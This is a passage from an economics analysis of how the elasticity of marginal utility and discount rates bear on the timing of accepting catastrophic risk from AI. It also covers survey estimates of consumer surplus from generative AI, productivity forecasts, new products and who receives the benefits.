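Groom and Maddison found that their British estimates were close enough to pool. The pooled estimate is 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61, which excludes the Treasury's long-standing value of 1. The interval is narrow because they assume that every method measures the same quantity. If the methods don't, the uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates.

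### Which meaning matters for timing

The choice of date depends on aversion to uneven consumption over time. But the government has to judge this aversion on behalf of society, and a homeowner's choice of mortgage is a poor guide to that judgement.

Evidence about inequality is more useful, provided we accept the moral premise that, apart from the pure discount rate, the planner doesn't care when people live. An extra £100 for someone with twice today's average consumption is then worth the same whether that person is a well-paid worker now or an average citizen in 35 years. The way a society treats its richer members today therefore shows how it should treat richer future generations.

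Surveys of happiness offer a more direct measure, because they record how well-being changes with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility range from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate is 1.26. People might use the top of a happiness scale differently from the middle, which would bias the result, but correcting for this lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24. The surveys agree closely, although the results still depend on one person's 7 out of 10 meaning roughly the same as another's.

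In a 2023 meta-analysis that Freeman and Groom summarise, Acland and Greenberg put the central value of η at 1.6 and recommend testing values from 1.2 to 2. Estimates from taxes, happiness surveys and this meta-analysis suggest an η between about 1.2 and 1.6 for the timing question. Chetty's estimate is a reason to keep 1 in the range.

### What experts and governments use

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The average recommended η was 1.35, but the median and the most common answer were both 1. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when recommending a discount rate, so they may not have put much weight on the η they gave. In another survey, the median among philosophers was 1.25. In Freeman and Groom's 2026 consultation, the median was 1 overall and 1.4 among invited specialists, only nine of whom answered.

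In climate economics, Stern and Nordhaus chose values of η at opposite ends of the plausible range. Stern used 1, with growth of 1.3 percent, and Nordhaus used 2, with growth of 2 percent. Nordhaus later lowered his η to 1.45.

The British Treasury used an η of 1 in its discount rate from 2003, even though it cited estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It used 1.3 when comparing rich and poor people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both purposes. They say a single value is convenient for officials but accept that the two concepts differ. 1.25 is a reasonable compromise between the expert surveys and the higher British estimates, but no single study establishes it.

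The British government has since cut its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent (University of York 2026). Freeman and Groom recommended the cut while raising η, so the lower rate is not evidence of a lower η. Their recommended rate was still lower because they also reduced expected growth from 2 to 1.5 percent and changed how the rate allows for risk. They rejected the old allowance of 1 percentage point for catastrophe, partly because a 1 percent yearly chance that society ends would mean a 63 percent chance within a century.

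Circular A-4, a White House document, is the main American guidance on the costs and benefits of regulation. Its 2023 edition set η at 1.4 for weighting gains to rich and poor people, but based its 2 percent discount rate on government bond yields. In 2025, President Trump ordered officials to withdraw that edition and restore the 2003 one, which prescribes rates of 3 and 7 percent based on market returns. Since neither edition derives its discount rates from η, the rates provide no official estimate of η for a choice about timing.

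### A check from the value of life

η also determines how quickly people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer. This provides an independent check, because economists have estimated that relationship directly.

In money, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, the numerator rises by 1/v percent and the denominator falls by η percent, so the value of a year of life rises by

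η + 1/v percent

This is its income elasticity if consumption rises in proportion to income. With v at 6, the elasticity is 1.17 if η is 1, 1.42 if η is 1.25, 1.67 if η is 1.5 and 2.17 if η is 2.

The published figures are often much lower. In a 2003 review of wage studies from several countries, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 0.6 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Subtracting 1/v gives an η of 0.3 to 0.4. But Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004) used American wages from 1940 to 1980 and estimated the rise at 1.5 to 1.7 percent, which implies an η of 1.3 to 1.5. Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak (2010) used data that tracked the same workers over several years and estimated it at about 1.4 percent, which implies an η of about 1.3.

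In Jones's models, society becomes more cautious only if the value of life rises faster than consumption. With an elasticity of 0.55, the ratio of the two, v, would fall as people got richer, and they would accept more risk. With an elasticity of 1.6, v would rise from 6 to 10 once consumption had grown about 2.3-fold.

The low figures may be misleading because they mostly compare people by current income, which varies more than lifetime consumption. If someone with 1 percent more income consumes only 0.7 percent more, an income elasticity of 0.55 corresponds to a consumption elasticity of 0.79 and an η of about 0.6, which is closer to the historical figures but still below them. The historical figures may be too high. American workers became richer between 1940 and 1980, but they also lived longer and may have come to expect safer workplaces, and a comparison over time can include these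 effects in the estimated effect of income.

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow pointed out in 2005 that the low elasticities are hard to reconcile with the risk aversion that economists usually assume. Either the estimates are wrong or a single utility function can't describe both kinds of choice. The historical comparison is more relevant to a society growing richer over decades. It agrees well with the other evidence but is too weak to rule out an η below 1.

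The threshold for extra years of life doesn't depend on η. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance similarly leaves the ηg term out of the discount rate for health benefits, which lowers the rate from 3.5 to 1.5 percent.

### Incomes far above today's

The surveys and tax records behind these estimates include some people with ten times the average income, but few with much more. Average consumption would take 116 years to rise tenfold at 2 percent annual growth, 24 years at 10 percent, and 9 years at 30 percent. Within a decade or two, an AI boom could therefore take the average person beyond the incomes that most of the evidence covers.

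The assumption that η stays constant then matters a lot. The table compares three utility functions that all have an η of 1.5 today. In the second, people need a third of today's consumption to subsist, and utility is the logarithm of whatever they have above that. The third is u(c) = −e^(−1.5c), with today's consumption set to 1, and under it people approach satiation quickly.

| Utility function | η after consumption doubles | η after it rises tenfold | Value of an extra dollar after doubling, relative to today | Value after a tenfold rise |
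|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | 3.2% |
| Logarithm above subsistence | 1.2 | 1.03 | 40% | 6.9% |
| Rapid satiation | 3 | 15 | 22% | 0.0001% |

After a doubling, the first two functions still give similar results. After a tenfold rise, an extra dollar is worth twice as much under the second as under the first, and almost nothing under the third. With 10 percent growth and a ρ of 1 percent, the break-even growth rate at that point would be 16 percent under the first function, about 11 percent under the second and 151 percent under the third.

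In the happiness surveys, Layard and colleagues found similar values of η in different parts of the population. This is evidence against rapid satiation at today's incomes, because richer groups would have shown much higher values if η rose in proportion to income. The surveys are much less useful for distinguishing between the first two functions, which differ mainly at very low and very high incomes.

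An η above 1 today doesn't prove that utility has a ceiling. Under the subsistence function, η approaches 1 as people get richer, and utility keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. In Jones's first model, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, switching from a constant η of 1.5 to this function lengthens the best period of AI use from 8 years to 15 and raises the total risk from 8 to 14 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that the world can survive forever also depends on η staying above 1 at incomes nobody has experienced.

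Part of the satisfaction of a high income may come from having more than the neighbours, which growth that reaches everyone can't provide. Suppose a 1 percent rise for everybody is worth as much to each person as a 0.5 percent rise for that person alone. The η for shared growth is then halfway between 1 and the η for individuals, so an individual value of 1.5 becomes 1.25, and 1.25 becomes 1.125. If social comparison matters this much, the happiness surveys overstate the η a government should use for benefits everyone shares.

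Analysts have no good reason to expect η to stay exactly constant over a tenfold rise in consumption. For an AI boom, they should at least repeat their calculations with an η that falls toward 1 and with one that rises. Freeman and Groom similarly recommend a full welfare analysis, instead of a standard discount rate, for public projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate.

### The break-even rates that follow

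The next table applies the main estimates to the timing question, with a pure discount rate of 1 percent. The last column is for a government that thinks consumption is equally likely to grow by 2 or 10 percent a year over the next twenty years. It gives the average yearly growth in benefits that would make it worth waiting the full twenty years, if the benefits are the same at either growth rate.

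| Basis for η | η | 2% growth | 10% growth | Equal chances of 2% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty; median expert | 1 | 3% | 11% | 5.5% |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | 3.5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Groom and Maddison, rounded | 1.5 | 4% | 16% | 7.0% |
| Acland and Greenberg's central value | 1.6 | 4.2% | 17% | 7.3% |
| Top of Acland and Greenberg's range | 2 | 5% | 21% | 8.3% |

At 2 percent growth, the threshold is between 3 and 4.2 percent for values of η from 1 to 1.6. Freeman and Groom's own figures for Britain, with a ρ of 0.5 percent and growth of 1.5 percent, give about 2.4 percent.

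If growth were certain to be 6 percent, the thresholds would be 7 percent for an η of 1 and 13 percent for an η of 2. The thresholds in the last column are well below these because uncertainty about growth favours waiting. Much of this difference disappears if AI's benefits and people's wealth rise together.

None of the values of η in the table is below 1. On these estimates, waiting is therefore never worthwhile if a unit of risk always raises consumption by the same percentage. For waiting to be worthwhile, that percentage has to rise over time. When consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the percentage has to rise by more than 1 percent a year if η is 1, and by more than 2.2 percent if η is 1.6. When consumption grows by 10 percent a year, these thresholds are 1 percent and 7 percent.

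Disagreement about η matters less than uncertainty about growth. Increasing η from 1 to 1.6 raises the threshold by about 1 percentage point at 2 percent growth and by 6 points at 10 percent growth. Increasing growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the threshold by 8 points if η is 1 and by almost 13 if η is 1.6.

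## How fast AI's benefits grow, and who receives them

If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, waiting to accept the risk is worthwhile only if the benefit per unit of risk grows by more than about 3 to 4 percent a year. Economists have begun to estimate how much AI is worth to its users and how quickly that value is rising, but nobody has yet estimated the benefit per unit of catastrophic risk.

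### What chatbots are worth to Americans

*Consumer surplus* is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. To estimate it for generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would have wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these amounts by twelve months and by the number of adult users gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion for July 2025 and $172 billion for March 2026. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page gives $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier and roughly 1 percent of American consumption.

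A small group of users accounts for much of the total. In March 2026, the median user would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12 percent of users refused even $500. The calculation counts each of these users at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. They may value access at much more than that, or they may have refused sums they would accept if actually offered the money.

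The growth rate is also uncertain. For July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that 48 percent of adults used generative AI, but that figure is from early 2025, and the same data show 55 percent by August. Using 55 percent raises the July 2025 surplus to $133 billion and cuts growth over the following year from 58 to 37 percent. An earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), doesn't help to establish a trend because it adds no new information about how much users value AI. Collis calculated it by applying the same $98 a month to 82 million users.

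### Productivity and growth

The effect on the wider economy is harder to find. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity growth since the arrival of generative AI has been well above both its own usual pace and the rate for the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour across American business rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

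Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised national productivity. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw the first signs of a rise in the data available by March 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist behind the surplus estimates, argues that the gains are already measurable. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, that the data are noisy and that spending on data centres could explain some of the growth. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find only small effects on national productivity so far and think most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. They expect large effects later. Their explanation fits the timing better, since most companies still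 use AI lightly or not at all.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the paper's own survey, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the years to 2030 and in the years to 2050. For a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent among economists and 5.3 percent among AI experts.

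Economists gave that rapid scenario a 14 percent chance in a survey that closed in February 2026. They might now give it more weight, because later that year AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Faster technical progress may therefore change the growth forecasts less than one would expect.

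### Why none of these figures is b

If b were 37 or 58 percent a year, waiting would be right at every value of η considered so far, even if consumption grew by 10 percent. But the surveys measure the value of all the AI people already use, while the timing decision depends on what the next advance would add. Surplus rose by about $7 billion a month between July 2025 and March 2026, but by less than $3 billion a month over the next four months. Four months of survey data could easily mislead, but they illustrate how the total can keep growing while each advance adds less.

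Some of the growth also came from new users, and adding users doesn't require a more dangerous system. New users account for about a third of the increase up to March 2026. They account for all of the increase after that, because the value per user fell slightly.

The larger gap is in the estimates of risk, by which the benefit is divided. No real figures exist, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose one year's best new system adds $50 billion of benefit and 0.01 percentage points of catastrophe risk, and the next year's adds $75 billion and 0.02 points. The benefit has risen by half, but the benefit per 0.01 points of risk has fallen from $50 billion to $37.5 billion, so waiting a year would have been a mistake even without discounting. If safety research had instead cut the second system's risk to 0.005 points, the benefit per 0.01 points would have tripled, from $50 billion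 to $150 billion.

A survey could measure the benefit of a single advance fairly easily by asking how much people would have to be paid to go back to last year's models, rather than to give up AI altogether. The amount might be small, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Researchers would then have to divide it by the risk that the new models added, which assessors cannot reliably estimate. The survey would also miss AI's effect on science, which could bring the largest benefits and the most serious dangers.

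If η is 1 or more, a forecast that AI will add a steady amount to growth is also no reason to delay, unless the risk of each advance is falling. Suppose each year's advance carries one unit of risk and permanently raises everyone's income by 1 percent. After twenty years AI has raised incomes by over 20 percent, but each unit of risk still adds the same 1 percent as at the start.

### What could make the benefits grow

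If η is 1 or more, waiting can be justified only if the percentage gain from a unit of risk rises. A larger economy gives AI more to improve, but that isn't enough on its own.

More capable models could bring larger benefits. A system that drafts letters saves office workers some time, but one that runs a laboratory could speed up every industry that depends on research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that economists agree faster research is the most likely way for AI to raise growth. But the systems that could do the most for research may also be the most dangerous, in which case the benefit per unit of risk could rise or fall.

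The third possible source of growth is investment by the companies that use AI. To get much out of a new technology, they have to retrain staff and reorganise work. The statistics don't count these changes as output, so measured productivity stagnates or falls while companies spend time and money on them. It rises later, when the changes start to increase output. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Jones mentions electricity and information technology as precedents.

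The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of today's weak productivity figures. It is also a reason to wait, but only if companies can prepare for a new system before its release. Suppose a new system requires three years of reorganisation before it raises productivity. If companies can reorganise around the AI they already have, a system released in five years will raise productivity at once, and waiting raises the benefit per unit of risk. If they can start only when the new system arrives, releasing it five years later delays its benefits by five years, and companies still need three years to reorganise. The J-curve then adds nothing to b. Companies learn a lot about a technology by using it, so the second case is probably more accurate for systems that differ greatly from today's.

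### What could slow them

Since the most valuable uses tend to come first, later improvements add less unless they make entirely new uses possible.

Work that AI can't do also limits the gains. Suppose a product needs two kinds of task in fixed proportions, each accounting for half the cost, and AI speeds up only one of them. Doubling the speed of that task raises output per dollar by 33 percent. Doubling it again adds 20 percent, and a third doubling adds 11 percent. Even if the task became free, output per dollar would only be twice its original level. In a related effect that economists call *Baumol's cost disease*, spending shifts toward whatever is not getting cheaper, so progress elsewhere matters less and less.

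A bottleneck may be temporary. If a later system could do the other half of the work, it would bring a much larger gain than the third doubling did. In that case b would be low for years and then rise sharply, and a government might do well to save some of its allowance for the system that removes the bottleneck. Some limits may be permanent, however. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lists natural resources, historical artefacts, governance and the human touch as candidates, and gives about a one-in-three chance that such a limit permanently holds back measured growth before it has risen tenfold.

 

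### AI also raises the threshold

AI raises g as well as b because it makes people richer. The next table converts the growth forecasts for 2050 into break-even rates, using a pure discount rate of 1 percent. It treats GDP growth as growth in consumption per person, which slightly overstates the thresholds if the population is growing.

| Median forecast for 2050 | Growth | Threshold if η = 1 | Threshold if η = 1.5 | Threshold if η = 2 |
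|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 8% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 11.6% |

Even the AI experts' forecast gives thresholds well below those for 10 percent growth, which is slightly above the top of the experts' usual range for the rapid scenario. If safety research halved the risk of a given advance every five years, it would by itself add about 14 percentage points to b, enough to justify waiting in every row.

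Current GDP figures are a poor guide to g. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes part of that to data centres. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a 37 percent rate. A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, but people become richer only when they benefit from what it produces. Marginal utility depends on consumption, so using GDP growth during an investment boom could set the threshold too high.

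### New products can keep money valuable

The thresholds also assume that people who consume more get less from each extra dollar, regardless of what products exist. But Trammell shows in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that new products can keep extra dollars valuable as people get richer, as well as raise the ceiling on utility.

In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption evenly over all available products, and marginal utility depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the range of products both double, people have the same amount of each product as before, and an extra dollar is worth just as much. With n as the yearly growth of the product range, the break-even rate becomes

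ρ + η(g − n)

The table shows the effect for an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 1 percent.

| Growth of the product range | Threshold at 2% consumption growth | Threshold at 10% consumption growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 16% |
| Half as fast as consumption | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| As fast as consumption | 1% | 1% |

New products therefore weaken the case for using the allowance early, most of all when growth is fast. In the bottom row, growing wealth is no reason to use it early.

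Only products that differ greatly from existing ones count toward n. Trammell's example of a product that doesn't count is a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which gives people nothing they couldn't get by buying two loaves. Many current uses of AI are more like the larger loaf than like a new product. In the March 2026 survey, 83 percent of users used AI to look for information, which they could already do in other ways. Nobody has a good measure of n, and the historical evidence is imprecise. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* (2005) concludes that welfare, with new goods included, grew by 1.5 to 10 percent a year from 1800 to 2000, depending on the method.

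The correction can also count the same effect twice. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the product range grows by 1 percent, and the true η is 3. Marginal utility then falls by 3 percent a year. An economist who estimated η from how people save, ignoring new products, would get 1.5, since 1.5 × 2 is also 3. That estimate already includes the effect of new products, so subtracting n would make the threshold too low. The correction should be applied only to estimates from a single date, such as those based on taxes or happiness surveys. If new products mattered a lot, those estimates should be clearly higher than the ones based on saving. In Britain, both are around 1.5 or 1.6, which is weak evidence that the effect has been small. AI could make it larger, but a government that holds AI back can't count on the products AI would have invented.

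Trammell's later essay shows that the threshold can also differ between goods. In one example, the supply of food grows by 5 percent a year and that of string quartets, a newer good, by 1 percent. Measured growth slows as people spend more on quartets, even though quartets make them better off. With a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5 for each good, an advance that provides more food should wait only if the extra food it offers grows by more than about 8.5 percent a year. For quartets, the threshold is 2.5 percent. If AI soon makes software and writing abundant, there will be little reason to delay a risk to get more of them later, but better care for the elderly might still be worth waiting for.

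New products could also make the hazard fall more slowly than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Trammell points out that richer people have less reason to shift their spending to safety if there are new things to buy. More generally, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), standard models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to give up consumption for other goods.

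### Benefits that reach poor people

Average consumption can also be misleading because the people who benefit may consume far more or less than average. At an η of 1.5, an extra dollar adds about 89 times as much welfare for someone living on a twentieth of average consumption as for someone at the average. If just 1 percent of AI's benefits went to people that poor and the rest to people with average consumption, that 1 percent would account for almost half of the total welfare gain.

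This makes AI more valuable, but it doesn't by itself favour either date. If poor people remain at a twentieth of the average, the factor of 89 applies both now and later, so it cancels out. The best timing depends on whether their share of the benefits changes and how fast their own consumption grows.

Suppose poor people's share of the benefits would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent over twenty years, as phones and electricity reach more villages. The welfare from each dollar of benefits would then nearly triple, equivalent to adding 5.3 percentage points to b, the annual growth rate of the benefits. At ordinary growth rates, that alone would justify waiting. But if a technology reaches poor people only some years after rich people start using it, releasing it later also delays when the poor get it, and waiting no longer has this advantage.

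The break-even condition uses the consumption growth of the people who benefit, rather than average consumption growth. With an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 1 percent, the threshold is 7 percent for people whose consumption grows by 4 percent a year, and 1.75 percent for people whose consumption grows by 0.5 percent. People in poor countries that are catching up quickly therefore have more reason to want AI's benefits early. People who will still be poor in twenty years have less reason, because they will need an extra dollar about as much then as now.

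AI could determine which group is larger. Karger and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI concentrates profits in the richest economies and closes off the routes poorer countries used to grow quickly in the twentieth century. They also cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute. Average growth of 18 percent would put the threshold at 28 percent. For workers whose consumption was falling by 2 percent a year, the threshold would be −2 percent, so a benefit that reached them would be worth more later even if it shrank by a little less than 2 percent a year.

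The evidence within the United States is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income is only weakly related to how much users value AI. If a poor user and a rich user both value the tools at $100, the poor user gains more welfare, because $100 matters more to someone poor. This is encouraging, but it covers only existing users of cheap chatbots. The gains from owning AI companies will be much less equal. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050.

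New products may also favour the rich. *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017) finds that prices rose 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for American households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. Over twenty years, that gap would add up to about 14 percent. Companies introduced more products for richer customers, and the competition held down the prices of similar existing products. New products may therefore keep extra money valuable mainly for people who are already rich.

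Jones observes that poor people might also be more willing to gamble their lives for much higher living standards. In his first model, with 10 percent growth, a hazard of 2 percent and an η of 1.5, the average American would refuse to use the AI, while someone with half the average consumption would want to use it for a little over four years. But the calibration fails for the very poor. At an η of 1.5, it implies that life on less than a sixteenth of average American consumption is worse than death, and people that poor don't behave as if it were.

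*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that this view makes the best launch date earlier, because the old and the gravely ill count as worse off and have the least time left to wait for new treatments. But the conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. A child killed in an AI catastrophe would have had a much shorter life than an 80-year-old who died during a delay, so a prioritarian who compares whole lives could favour more caution.

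Rich countries could give money to the poor now without risking catastrophe, and mostly choose not to. This is a more practical objection to every argument for taking risks on the poor's behalf. A government that gives poor foreigners little weight in its aid budget can't consistently give them a weight of 89 to justify an AI programme. The case for taking risks is stronger when the benefits are things money can't yet buy, such as a vaccine nobody has invented, or free services that spread without government help.
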